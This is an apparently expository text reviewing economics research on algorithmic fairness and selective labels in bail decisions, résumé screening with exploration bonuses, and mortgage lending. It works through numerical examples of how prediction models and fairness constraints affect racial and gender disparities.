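Arnold and colleagues' 2022 paper applies the same definition to the judges' own decisions. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap, or 62 percent, remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Comparing defendants with similar charges and records would have shown a gap 17 percent smaller, because some of the discrimination occurs through those characteristics.

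Discrimination was widespread, with at least 87 percent of judges releasing white and Black defendants with the same potential at different rates. The differences were larger among stricter judges, those who saw fewer Black defendants and those who were not new to the job. Another model, which required more assumptions, gave evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

At the same release rate, the algorithm's gap between comparable defendants was 7.9 points, nearly twice the judges' 4.2. Its overall gap was also larger, at 10.4 points against 6.8. This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' result, which concerns what a decision rule can achieve with good predictions. Arnold and colleagues tested one such rule, which applies a single cut-off to everyone's score, and found that it widened the disparity.

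An invented example shows how an algorithm can make better decisions than judges while discriminating more. There are 100 white and 100 Black defendants. In each group, 50 are safe, meaning they would commit no misconduct, and 50 are risky. Every policy releases 130 people.

| Policy | White released, safe / risky | Black released, safe / risky | Misconduct | Average gap between comparable people |
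|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 40 / 30 | 35 / 25 | 55 | 10 points |
| Algorithm | 48 / 24 | 42 / 16 | 40 | 14 points |
| Adjusted algorithm | 45 / 20 | 45 / 20 | 40 | 0 points |

The algorithm prevents 15 cases of misconduct and frees 15 more safe people, seven of them Black. A safe Black defendant's chance of release rises from 70 to 84 percent. But a safe white defendant's chance rises from 80 to 96 percent, and the algorithm is also more lenient towards risky white defendants than towards risky Black ones.

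The unadjusted algorithm results in less crime than the judges' decisions and fewer wrongly jailed people in both groups. It produces the same amount of misconduct as the adjusted algorithm but wrongly detains more Black defendants, who account for eight of its ten wrongful detentions. If both groups' outcomes count equally, welfare is the same under the two algorithms. If society gives more weight to the losses of Black defendants, the adjusted version is better. With the numbers in this example, the adjustment does not reduce welfare, but whether a real adjustment would is an empirical question.

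### Removing the difference from the inputs

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) tested such an adjustment on the New York data in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025. The paper covers linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The most common pretrial tools work this way.

In a linear model, the racial gap in scores between people with the same potential has a simple form:

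Gap = Σ β(k) · Γ(k)

β(k) is the weight on input *k*, and Γ(k) is the average difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Suppose Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely than comparable white defendants to have a felony conviction, because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly. If a conviction adds 0.10 to the predicted risk, this input raises Black defendants' average score by 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008, or 0.8 points.

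The repair subtracts Γ(k) from each input for every Black defendant. In the example, a conviction then counts as 0.92 instead of 1, and a clean record as −0.08 instead of 0. Once all the inputs are adjusted, no linear model that uses them can produce an average gap between comparable people. The developer then refits the weights.

Measurements of these differences should hold the potential for misconduct fixed. A common alternative removes the whole racial difference in each input, including any part that reflects a real difference in misconduct. Arnold and colleagues note that this generally fails to remove the gap between people with the same potential for misconduct, unless race and misconduct are unrelated.

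The differences have to describe all defendants, not only those released, so Arnold and colleagues estimated them by extending the trend across judges, as before. They used the same method to choose weights that minimise error across all defendants, which corrects for the selective labels.

The data covered 567,687 cases and 12 inputs, such as age, type of charge, past convictions and past missed court dates. Every input differed between Black and white defendants with the same potential, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. A conventional model, trained on released defendants without these corrections, gave Black defendants scores that were 2.5 points, or 8 percent, higher than those of comparable white defendants.

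The repair reduced this gap to zero and lowered mean squared error by 12.1 percent. The gain in accuracy came entirely from correcting for selection, though Arnold and colleagues call the overall result a rare "free lunch". That correction alone lowered the error by about 12.5 percent and left the racial gap almost unchanged. Adjusting the inputs as well removed the gap but raised the error by about half a percent, from 87.5 to 87.9 on a scale where the conventional model's error is 100.

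The conventional model's scores suggest why the correction helped. They averaged 31.1 percent for white defendants and 34.1 percent for Black defendants, below the misconduct rates of 34.6 and 43.6 percent that the earlier paper estimated from a slightly larger sample. The model generalized from the defendants judges released, who were safer than the rest. It underestimated risk more for Black defendants, which is what bias reversal would produce if judges had held them to a stricter standard. But Black defendants still received higher scores than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so both distortions were present.

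A 12.1 percent fall in squared error need not reduce crime or jailing by the same amount. If the correction mainly raises everybody's score, the ranking stays the same, and a court that releases a fixed share of defendants will release the same people. The racial adjustment does change decisions, because at the city's average detention rate, the conventional model recommended release about 5 percent less often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, and the adjusted model largely removed this difference.

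The results vary with the outcome and the shape of the trend. The conventional model's gap was 1.1 points for missed court dates alone and 2.4 for new arrests alone. Defendants' arrest records may carry more of the effect of past policing, but scores for missed court dates are also lower in general, because fewer people miss court than commit misconduct of either kind. For the model that corrects only for selection, the estimated gap was 2.1 points with a linear trend and 4.2 with a quadratic one.

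Two other repairs had similar accuracy. One chooses the weights so that the contributions of the different inputs cancel out. The other leaves the model unchanged and subtracts the average gap from Black defendants' final scores. This second repair also works for nonlinear models.

All three repairs use race explicitly, so they may be illegal. A court that uses a repaired model risks liability for disparate treatment, because people with the same record get different scores depending on their race. Using the conventional model also carries a legal risk, in this case for disparate impact, because people with the same potential get different scores. Arnold and colleagues describe the legal position as unclear.

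### Equal errors among the released

A developer might try to avoid these estimates by equalising error rates among released defendants, whose outcomes are known. This can leave unfairness in the full population, as Kallus and Zhou found with police stops. If earlier decision-makers gave one group less benefit of the doubt, the innocent or reliable members of that group who appear in the records have unusually good scores.

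Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants would all behave well if released. Of the white defendants, 90 have low risk scores and 10 have high ones, and judges release them all. Of the Black defendants, 60 have low scores and 40 have high ones, and judges release 54 of those with low scores but only 6 of those with high scores.

A developer now proposes to release everyone with a low score. In the records, this rule frees 90 percent of well-behaved white defendants and the same share of well-behaved Black defendants (54 out of 60), so it appears to provide equal opportunity. Among all well-behaved defendants, however, it frees 90 percent of white defendants and only 60 percent of Black defendants. Most of the rule's mistakes do not appear in the records because of the judges' earlier severity.

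A stricter constraint reduces the problem but does not solve it. When Kallus and Zhou adjusted their stop-and-frisk model to satisfy equalized odds, it targeted, in each racial group, 14 percent of the innocent people in the records. In their estimate for the whole city, it targeted 15 percent of innocent white people, 17 percent of innocent Black people and 22 percent of innocent white Hispanic people.

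Kallus and Zhou propose giving more weight to records that resemble the people missing from the data. In the bail example, the 6 high-scoring Black defendants would stand in for all 40. This method requires information about the people the decision-makers did not select, which courts have because they keep files on jailed defendants too. It also requires that the decisions depended only on recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if a judge's decision also depends on something unrecorded that the judge noticed at the hearing. Comparing lenient and strict judges does not require this assumption.

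Selection was a small problem in the New York data. When Arnold and colleagues built their adjusted model from released defendants alone, a gap of 0.2 points remained in the full population, which was not statistically significant. Judges had released 76 percent of white and 69 percent of Black defendants, so the records covered most people in both groups. Police stops cover a much smaller and less representative part of a city's population. A repair that would fail on police data may therefore work on bail data, although the accuracy gained by correcting for selection still depends on the variation between judges.

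### Judges with a score in front of them

The simulations treat an algorithm's recommendation as the decision, but in practice judges see a score and may override it. Since 2003, New York's judges have had a tool that predicts missed court dates, so these studies compare a new algorithm acting alone with judges who could already consult a simple score.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge that the city's Criminal Justice Agency supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab in building a newer algorithm. An updated tool came into use in November 2019 and, like the old one, is linear in a small number of characteristics. Arnold and colleagues tested a simple regression inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, and it recommended release for white defendants 6.7 percentage points more often than for comparable Black defendants. That result makes discrimination by simple tools plausible,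 but it does not measure discrimination by the tool New York uses.

Letting judges override the algorithm could help, since a judge may learn something at the hearing that is missing from the file. It could also bring back the mistakes and prejudice that the algorithm was supposed to reduce. According to Arnold and colleagues, studies of algorithms used in practice, in bail and elsewhere, have found mixed effects on both accuracy and racial disparities.

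The way a court presents the score also affects bail decisions. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, judges kept getting the same predictions, but the recommendations that came with them changed, and that change alone affected bail decisions. A fair prediction can therefore lead to unfair decisions if the recommendation is badly designed, or if judges follow it more readily for one group than another.

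Arnold and colleagues also simulated a remedy aimed at the judges instead of the software. A policymaker would estimate each judge's discrimination and set separate release quotas for white and Black defendants to eliminate it. Quotas on the most discriminatory judges reduced the average gap in release rates between comparable white and Black defendants by 36 percent, and quotas on all judges almost eliminated it. Quotas based on the raw difference in release rates slightly disadvantaged white defendants, because part of that difference reflected different rates of misconduct.

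## Résumé screening that tries unfamiliar candidates

An employer that rejects 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés has much thinner records than New York's courts, especially about the kinds of people it rarely interviews. A model trained on those records may keep rejecting such people, and then the employer never collects the evidence that could show the model was wrong. One way to get that evidence is exploration, which means choosing some candidates whose prospects are uncertain in order to learn how they turn out.

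Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested the idea on past job applications. Their paper, *Hiring as Exploration*, appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026.

### The firm and the three screeners

The data cover 88,666 applications, made from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at an American Fortune 500 company. About 58 percent of applicants were Asian and 29 percent were white. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but less than 5 percent of hires. Women made up about a third of applicants and about a third of hires.

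The firm's recruiters decide whom to interview based on online applications, without meeting the applicants. Only about one interview in ten leads to a hire, and interviews take skilled employees away from other work. Li and colleagues therefore measured each screener by its hiring yield, the share of its selected applicants whom the firm would hire after an interview.

The models were trained on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and the label was whether each person was hired. They selected from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, choosing as many as the recruiters had. The fixed model was trained only once. The updated model took applicants in rounds of 100, and after each round it added the outcomes of those it had selected to its training data and retrained.

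The third screener also retrains, but it adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. It is an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances instead of the most likely one. An applicant with characteristics *x* gets the score

Score(x) = P(x) + 1.96 × B(x)

B(x) = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

P(x) is the predicted chance of being hired after an interview, and x̄ is the average of the characteristics. The matrix V = Σ (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)′ sums how much the characteristics varied, individually and together, in the training data. Applicants get a larger bonus the more they differ from the average, especially in ways that were rare among past interviewees. The multiplier of 1.96 makes the score the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.

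Suppose the only recorded characteristic is whether someone studied theatre, and 100 of 2,500 past interviewees did. The bonus, including the multiplier, is then 0.19 for a theatre graduate and 0.01 for anyone else. If the model predicts a 0.20 chance for a theatre graduate and 0.30 for a business graduate, their scores are 0.39 and 0.31, so the theatre graduate gets the interview.

With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the bonus for the rare type is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of similar people already interviewed. After 300 more interviews with theatre graduates, the bonus falls to 0.09. If the firm still hires only 20 percent of them, a theatre graduate now scores 0.29 and the business graduate gets the interview with 0.32. If the firm has been hiring 35 percent of them, theatre graduates keep getting interviews, mostly because of their hiring rate.

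### Who was selected

Results for the fixed model appear only in an earlier draft, *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2021). The draft's other figures differ somewhat from those in the final version, so the table lists the two versions separately.

| Screener | Version | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 2021 draft | 10% | 35% | 10% |
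| Fixed model | 2021 draft | 2% | 42% | 24% |
| Updated model | 2021 draft | 5% | 40% | 35% |
| Model with bonus | 2021 draft | 24% | 48% | 33% |
| Human recruiters | Final | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Updated model | Final | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | Final | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

All the models had a much higher estimated yield than the recruiters, but only the one with the bonus also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants. Retraining alone made little difference to their share. The results for women are less stable, since the model with the bonus selected more women than retraining alone did in the draft but fewer in the final version.

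The algorithm selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, almost entirely in place of Asian applicants, whose share fell from 57 to 43 percent. The white share barely changed. The bonus is smaller for applicants with more common characteristics, and Asian was the most common racial category in the data.

Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger score bonuses on average. But when a firm interviews one applicant in twenty, a small bonus can move many people above the interview cutoff.

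### Outcomes for people the firm never interviewed

The firm knows the race and sex of nearly everyone who applied, so the shares in the table are counts. The yields are estimates, because a model often selects people the recruiters turned down. Li and colleagues calculated them in three ways.

The researchers first looked at applicants who had been interviewed. They trained another model to predict whom recruiters would pick and compared its selections with those of the hiring models. When each model selected half of the interviewees, the firm had hired 7 percent of those chosen only by the recruiter model and 17 percent of those chosen only by the updated model. The result for the model with the bonus was almost the same. This comparison would understate recruiters' skill if they were mainly good at screening out clearly unsuitable candidates, because it includes only people who reached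 an interview.

The yields in the table come from reweighting the interviewees' outcomes to represent everyone a model would select, much as Kallus and Zhou proposed for police records. The method assumes that recruiters did not act on anything missing from the data. They had little opportunity to do so, because they saw roughly the same information as the model.

Li and colleagues also checked this assumption by comparing randomly assigned strict and lenient recruiters, as the bail studies did with judges. If recruiters could spot promise not captured in the data, the few people strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than those let through by lenient ones, but they did not.

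The final method uses marginal candidates, who got an interview only because they were assigned by chance to a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5 percent of those the model with the bonus scored highly and 6.3 percent of those it scored low. For the updated model, the figures were 8.5 and 5.6 percent. Given the paper's standard errors, either gap could easily be due to chance, so the method that depends least on the recruiters' reasons gives the weakest support for a higher yield. The evidence about race is much clearer. Only 4.5 percent of the marginal candidates the updated model scored highly were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9 percent of those it scored low.

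None of these methods accounts for the number of vacancies. The recruiters chose 2,275 people to interview in the test period, and a yield of 27 percent would turn that many interviews into about 610 hires instead of about 230. If the firm has only 230 jobs to fill, better screening would let it fill them with about 840 interviews, which would save a good deal of staff time but not increase the number of hires.

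### "Hired" is a human judgement

An applicant who passes the first interview meets prospective colleagues, who grade technical skill, communication and "cultural fit" and then vote on an offer. The label therefore depends on these employees' opinions and on whether the applicant accepts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether software can improve the firm's decisions by the firm's own standards.

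The figures are consistent with label bias. Black and Hispanic people made up nearly 10 percent of those the recruiters chose but less than 5 percent of hires, which suggests that the firm hired them about half as often as other interviewees. Li and colleagues conclude that recruiters, seeking diversity, picked weaker candidates from these groups over stronger ones. The same pattern would appear if interviewers judged candidates from these groups more harshly.

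Exploration cannot correct labels that reflect interviewers' prejudice. The model would only learn sooner whom the interviewers reject, and would then stop selecting those people. When a simulation lowered a minority group's hiring rate, the model with the exploration bonus drastically cut the group's interviews. In the real data, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants did not decline over the 16 months, so interviewers were apparently willing to hire enough of the Black and Hispanic applicants the model chose.

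Job performance would be a better label, but the firm had ratings for only 180 of the hires in the analysis and promotion records for 233. Among these hires, the people recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating, while those the model with the bonus scored highly were more likely to be promoted. These data show no sign that recruiters were accepting a lower yield to get better workers, although ratings and promotions also reflect managers' opinions.

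### How a shortage of data becomes permanent

Neither retrained model measurably learned anything during the 16 months. The greater diversity came from the bonus itself rather than from anything the models learned through it. The models could add a candidate's outcome to their data only if recruiters had interviewed that candidate. If a model chose 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed five of them, only those five outcomes were added, so the model's uncertainty and bonuses stayed higher than they would have in live use.

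To see how the models might learn, Li and colleagues simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed. The model with the bonus soon selected almost only Black applicants. The updated model made the same shift much more slowly because it had selected so few Black applicants for interviews.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show that in theory the delay can last forever, even if no employer is prejudiced. In their model, firms take turns to hire one worker each and share what they learn. A worker's skill is

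y = x · θ(g) + ε

where *x* is what an employer can observe, such as test scores or references, and ε is luck. The weights θ(g) describe how to read those signals for group *g*. Firms estimate them separately for each group, since a reference letter, for example, may mean different things in different cultures. The true weights are the same for both groups, but the firms don't know this.

If the first few minority hires happen to perform badly, firms underestimate other minority candidates and hire from the majority, so they get no new data to correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda call this form of statistical discrimination perpetual underestimation.

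The outcome depends on how many majority candidates compete for each job. Suppose a typical majority candidate looks worse than the underrated minority candidate 30 percent of the time. With one candidate from each group, the minority candidate gets the job in 30 percent of rounds, and the estimate of minority candidates soon improves. With ten majority candidates, the minority candidate gets the job only if all ten look worse, which happens in about six rounds in a million.

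Komiyama and Noda measure the welfare loss as regret, the total difference in expected skill between the best available candidates and those hired. With one candidate from each group, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires cause about ten times the loss. Expected regret grows almost in proportion to the number of hires when there is one minority candidate and the number of majority candidates exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires, which is about 10 for 1,000 hires.

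The proposed remedy is a subsidy equal to the difference between the optimistic estimate of a worker's skill and the best estimate. If a minority candidate's skill is estimated at 6 but could plausibly be as high as 11, the firm receives 5 for hiring that person. For a majority candidate estimated at 10 and plausibly no higher than 10.5, it receives only 0.5. The firm then prefers the minority candidate, and everyone learns from the result. If the subsidy stops once the data are good enough, regret still grows just as slowly, and the total subsidy hardly grows with the number of hires.

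The Rooney Rule, named after an American football executive, requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. It ends the underestimation of minority candidates if the interviews reveal enough about them. But when an employer can interview only two people, the rule excludes the second-best majority candidate, who is often stronger than the best minority candidate. In a simulation, a permanent rule led to a larger loss than having no rule, while a rule that ended after 100 of 1,000 hires reduced the loss and made hiring fairer.

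The case for temporary affirmative action depends on assuming that the groups are equally skilled, in which case excluding either one always wastes talent. Komiyama and Noda note that fairness and efficiency may conflict if the groups differ in skill.

### Why a fixed cut-off cannot correct itself

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion without separate estimates for each group. If a cut-off starts too high and retraining never moves a rejected type of applicant above it, the policy can never become optimal, however much data it collects. This happens with learning methods that update only after mistakes, because a model that is right about everyone it accepted has no mistakes to learn from.

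In a simulation with American credit scores, lenders needed 70 percent of borrowers to repay. Those that began with a cutoff of 650 or higher ended up with practically useless models, even after sampling 10,000 applicants. Lenders with more lenient initial cutoffs ended up making nearly optimal decisions.

A policy can escape the trap if it gives every type of applicant some chance of acceptance. The decision-maker then weights each outcome by one divided by that chance. The chance need not be one half. One policy that Kilbertus and colleagues tested accepts everyone the model favours and gives the rest a chance that shrinks as their scores get worse. Accepting every *n*th applicant would also work.

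The biased system in the trust game corrected itself by accident because a few women still scored above its cut-off. Li and colleagues' updated model could also learn eventually, because it always filled a set number of interviews and chose some Black applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues' result applies when nobody from the rejected group is selected.

### Who pays for the experiments

Suppose a lender makes loans to a random 100 of the 1,000 applicants who fall below its cut-off. Each repaid loan earns 0.3 and each default costs 0.7. If 80 repay, the lender gains 10 from the test and can expect to gain 100 from each later group of 1,000 such applicants if it accepts them all. If only 50 repay, it loses 20 once and keeps its cut-off. The lender might accept that risk, but the 50 people who defaulted may be worse off than if it had refused them.

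Kilbertus and colleagues tested their policies on criminal justice records from Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the outcome. The randomized policies did slightly worse than a cut-off at first, but their cumulative results overtook it about halfway through the 200 rounds. They also treated racial groups more equally. The stakes are higher than in hiring, however, because the early harm would include crimes against people who never agreed to an experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues call releasing defendants by coin flip unethical.

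A failed experiment in résumé screening does much less harm, because the firm loses some interview time and can still decline to hire. The candidate loses time too, and the applicant with the higher predicted chance misses the interview. Per 100 interviews, the final estimates imply about 17 more hires with the bonus than with human recruiters, but 5 fewer than with the updated model, so the bonus may sacrifice some hires compared with the best ordinary software.

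Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in yield between the two retrained models, and the models' estimates were nearly identical by the end of the period, which weakens a firm's incentive to explore. Any advantage from learning should come later, and would be largest if applicants' quality changes. A large firm that hires continually and keeps its own records could collect some of that benefit. In Komiyama and Noda's model, each employer hires only once and the benefit goes entirely to others, so a government has to pay employers to explore. Real firms fall between these two cases.

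Li and colleagues add that a single firm may do well by finding strong candidates its rivals overlook. If every firm explored, they would compete for the same people and each would gain less. But this would not be a failure for society, because firms would be competing for people whom employers used to ignore.

### Whether the bonus is lawful

The bonus depends on race and sex if those characteristics are recorded, so two people with the same résumé can receive different scores. This raises the problem of disparate treatment, and Li and colleagues called it "a legal gray area" in their 2021 draft. The ordinary updated model would have the same problem if it used those characteristics, and its results could also lead to a claim of disparate impact. The shares in the final paper imply that it selected Black and Hispanic applicants at less than a third of the rate for everyone else. The model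 with the bonus selected them at about twice the rate for everyone else, so Asian and white applicants could complain.

Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and sex from both the prediction and the bonus. The Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24 to 14 percent, close to their 13 percent share of all applicants and still above the recruiters' figure. The yield fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent, because the model no longer counted being Asian as a common trait and gave more credit for unusual studies and work histories.

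A quota requiring the updated model to match the applicants' racial make-up cut its yield to about 10 percent, no better than the recruiters'. Li and colleagues blame the timing, since the quota forced the model to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant per round, whether that round's candidates were strong or weak. But those applicants made up only 19 percent of the people selected, so even if the firm had hired none of them, a 32 percent yield among the rest would have left the overall yield at 26 percent. Either the quota also worsened the choices among white and Asian applicants or the estimate is unreliable, so this result is weak evidence against quotas in general.

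## Lending, and rules meant to protect borrowers

Many fairness constraints push lenders to approve more people in a disadvantaged group. A default can harm the borrower as well as the lender, so this helps the group only if enough of the extra borrowers repay. But the lender's records may understate how many would repay, in which case a constraint can correct the mistake.

### What better prediction changes

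Even without a fairness rule, a new prediction method changes who gets credit and at what price. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) studies this change in the American mortgage market. An earlier version, presented as slides (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020), describes 9.4 million loans from 2009 to 2013, with each borrower's race, income, credit score and later payments. It counts borrowers as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years.

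The older method was a logistic regression that grouped income, credit score and loan size relative to the property's value into bands and added up the effect of each. The newer one was a random forest, which can also account for combinations, such as a credit score that matters more at some incomes than at others. On loans held back for testing, both methods explained little of the variation in defaults. The share explained (R²) was about 0.028 for the regression and 0.032 for the forest, a relative increase of about 14 percent.

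A more flexible method leaves the average prediction unchanged but spreads individual predictions further apart, so some borrowers look safer than before and others look riskier. Black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely to be rated high risk.

This could happen in two ways. Fuster and colleagues call the first flexibility. Suppose default risk is 2 percent in the middle of a characteristic's range and 6 percent at both ends. A straight-line model cannot fit this U shape, so it predicts roughly the same risk for everyone. A flexible model can fit it, and correctly predicts higher average risk for a group with more members at the ends.

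In another case, the characteristic has no bearing on default, but one group defaults more often for other reasons and has more members at both ends of its range. A flexible model again predicts higher risk at the ends, this time because being there is a sign of group membership. Members of other groups at the ends are then charged for a risk they don't carry. This makes the characteristic a proxy for race, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation.

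To compare the two, they added race to the older regression model and measured how much of the total gain in accuracy that produced. Flexibility accounted for 92 or 93 percent of the gain in R², depending on whether they added race or switched to the random forest first. It accounted for 69 or 94 percent of the gain in average precision, another measure of accuracy. The forest was also somewhat better than the regression at predicting which borrowers were Black or Hispanic.

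These percentages refer to accuracy across all borrowers, of whom Black and Hispanic borrowers are a minority. Knowing race could therefore add little to overall accuracy and still change the predictions for those borrowers considerably. But the 2022 article also provides more direct evidence, attributing the wider gaps in interest rates mainly to flexibility.

### Easier approval, dearer loans

Fuster and colleagues then simulated a competitive market in which each borrower gets the interest rate at which a lender just breaks even. A higher rate brings in more money but also makes default more likely, so for some people no rate lets a lender break even, and lenders refuse them. The table compares the results under the two methods and gives interest rates in percentage points above or below the market average.

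| Group | Approved, older / newer | Average rate, older / newer |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% / 93.3% | −0.108 / −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% / 91.1% | −0.083 / −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% / 86.4% | −0.031 / −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% / 79.3% | 0.022 / 0.060 |

The gap in approvals between white non-Hispanic and Black applicants narrowed from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points, while the gap in interest rates grew from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. The increase in the rate gap comes to about $90 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. An auditor who looked only at approvals would record an improvement. In a VoxEU column, the researchers draw the same contrast, writing that machine learning helps disadvantaged groups get a mortgage but that the unequal effects appear in what they pay.

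The gap in rates is wider partly because of the extra approvals. Black and Hispanic borrowers whom both methods would approve paid on average 0.04 points below the market under the older method and 0.03 below under the newer one. Those whom only the newer method approved paid 1.00 point above the market. White and Asian borrowers approved by both methods gained, going from 0.10 to 0.12 points below the market. Much of the higher average for Black and Hispanic borrowers therefore reflects expensive loans to people who would otherwise have had none. Whether those people are better off depends on what else they could have done.

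The data cover only mortgages that lenders made, so they have the same selective labels problem as the bail and hiring cases. The simulated interest rates also depend on how strongly a higher rate causes default. The effect in the data was about 1.7 times the causal one, so Fuster and colleagues scaled it down. They also kept to standard loans with full documentation, where lenders were less likely to have acted on information outside the file.

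### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), found that a widely used American credit score, VantageScore 3.0, is a noisier indicator of default risk for groups that lenders have traditionally underserved. The noise comes mainly from these groups' credit reports, which often contain little information, and much less from the way the model fits the data. More advanced prediction technology cannot remove this noise because it cannot extract information that a credit report doesn't contain.

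Noise alone can shut a group out. Take a lender that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. If a borrower repays with probability *p*, the expected profit is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. In a group of 100 applicants, 50 are strong and repay with probability 0.9, and 50 are weak and repay with probability 0.6. The score sorts them into two equal halves, but sometimes puts a person in the wrong half.

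| Applicants the score sorts correctly | Repayment, upper / lower half | Loans | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 / 0.60 | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.84 / 0.66 | 50 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

With a 60 percent score, even the upper half is below 0.8, so 50 strong applicants get no loans, and the lender loses as well. This happens even though nobody in the example is prejudiced, the score is calibrated, and the group is exactly as creditworthy as one with thick credit files.

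Whether noise excludes applicants or admits them depends on the lender's cut-off. A lender that needed a repayment chance of only 0.7 would approve everyone if it used the 60 percent score, including the weak applicants whom a precise score would have identified. Noise excludes a group when the group's average repayment chance is below what the lender requires, which is more likely for a group with lower average scores.

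Blattner and Nelson estimated a model of the US mortgage market and concluded that closing this information gap can bring substantial gains. In their simulations, disparities between groups shrink when scores are equally precise for each group. Equal precision requires more data about people with thin credit files, and some of that data exists only after someone lends to them. Exploration addresses the same problem in hiring.

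### The lender's break-even point and the borrower's

A regulator might require lenders to approve the same share of each group without correcting the bias in the data. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how such a rule affects borrowers' later credit scores.

In their simulations, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. The expected change is

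75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

so a loan helps the borrower on average when *p* is above two-thirds. The lender in the earlier example needs 0.8. Between the two points lie people whom a loan would help and whom a profit-seeking lender turns away. Below two-thirds, a loan costs the lender money and damages the borrower's credit too.

Now suppose everyone in group A repays with probability 0.9. Of every 100 members of group B, 20 repay with probability 0.9, 20 with 0.7, 30 with 0.6, 20 with 0.5 and 10 with 0.4. Without any rule, the lender approves all of A and the 20 percent of B most likely to repay. A rule then requires equal approval rates, and the lender picks the common rate that earns the most in total. That rate depends on the relative size of the groups.

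| Size of A relative to B | Common approval rate | Average score change in B | Profit per 100 members of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than B | 20% | +10.5 | +10 |
| 1 to 2 times | 40% | +12.0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 times | 70% | +7.5 | −30 |
| 3 to 4 times | 90% | 0 | −60 |
| More than 4 times | 100% | −6.0 | −80 |

Without the rule, group B's average score rises by 10.5 points. If A is slightly larger than B, the rule makes B's score rise by more than that. If A is much larger, the lender accepts heavy losses on B to keep its profitable customers in A, and B's average score falls. If A is smaller than B, the lender meets the rule by cutting A's approval rate from 100 to 20 percent. B then gains nothing from the rule, and A's average improvement drops from 52.5 points to 10.5.

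Liu and colleagues prove more generally that as a lender approves more of a group, the group's average score change first rises, then falls, and may become negative. As long as the lender's break-even point is above the borrower's, lending purely for profit never lowers the group's average score. Requiring equal approval rates across groups can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and a drop is more likely the smaller that group is.

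The test used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with the population set at 18 percent Black and 82 percent white. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned. At the higher ratio, the lender needs a repayment chance of about 0.91, so it approves fewer people in both groups, and the common approval rate includes fewer borrowers whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds.

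Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, did not lower Black borrowers' average score in either case. At the four-to-one ratio it had about the same effect as no constraint. But it can leave a disadvantaged group with fewer loans. Suppose that out of every 100 members, the disadvantaged group, B, has 30 who repay with probability 0.9 and 70 who repay with probability 0.1, while group A has 40 at 0.9 and 60 at 0.7. If the lender approves only the members at 0.9, it approves 79 percent of B's would-be repayers but only 46 percent of A's, because many of A's are among the 60 it refuses. If the groups are the same size, the cheapest way for the lender to equalise the two figures is to cut B's approval rate from 30 percent to about 17 percent.

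The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, and different values could move the borrower's break-even point. The averages also hide the risk to individual borrowers. At a repayment chance of 0.7, the expected gain is 7.5 points, but three borrowers in ten lose 150. A credit score is also a narrow measure of welfare, since it leaves out what the borrower did with the money. Someone who used a loan to train for a better job may be glad they borrowed, even after missing payments.

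Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that raises B's scores the most for a limited loss of profit. In the example with five types of borrower, a lender willing to give up 10 in profit per 100 members of B would approve 40 percent of them, whatever A's size and approval rate. This requires a good estimate of how loans change people's finances, which lenders may not have.

### Lending below break-even and profiting later

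Lending to borrowers who fall between the two break-even points might eventually benefit the lender too. A borrower who repays with probability 0.79 costs the lender 0.05 on average, but that borrower's score rises by an expected 28 points. If the same people return for another loan, they will be better applicants on average.

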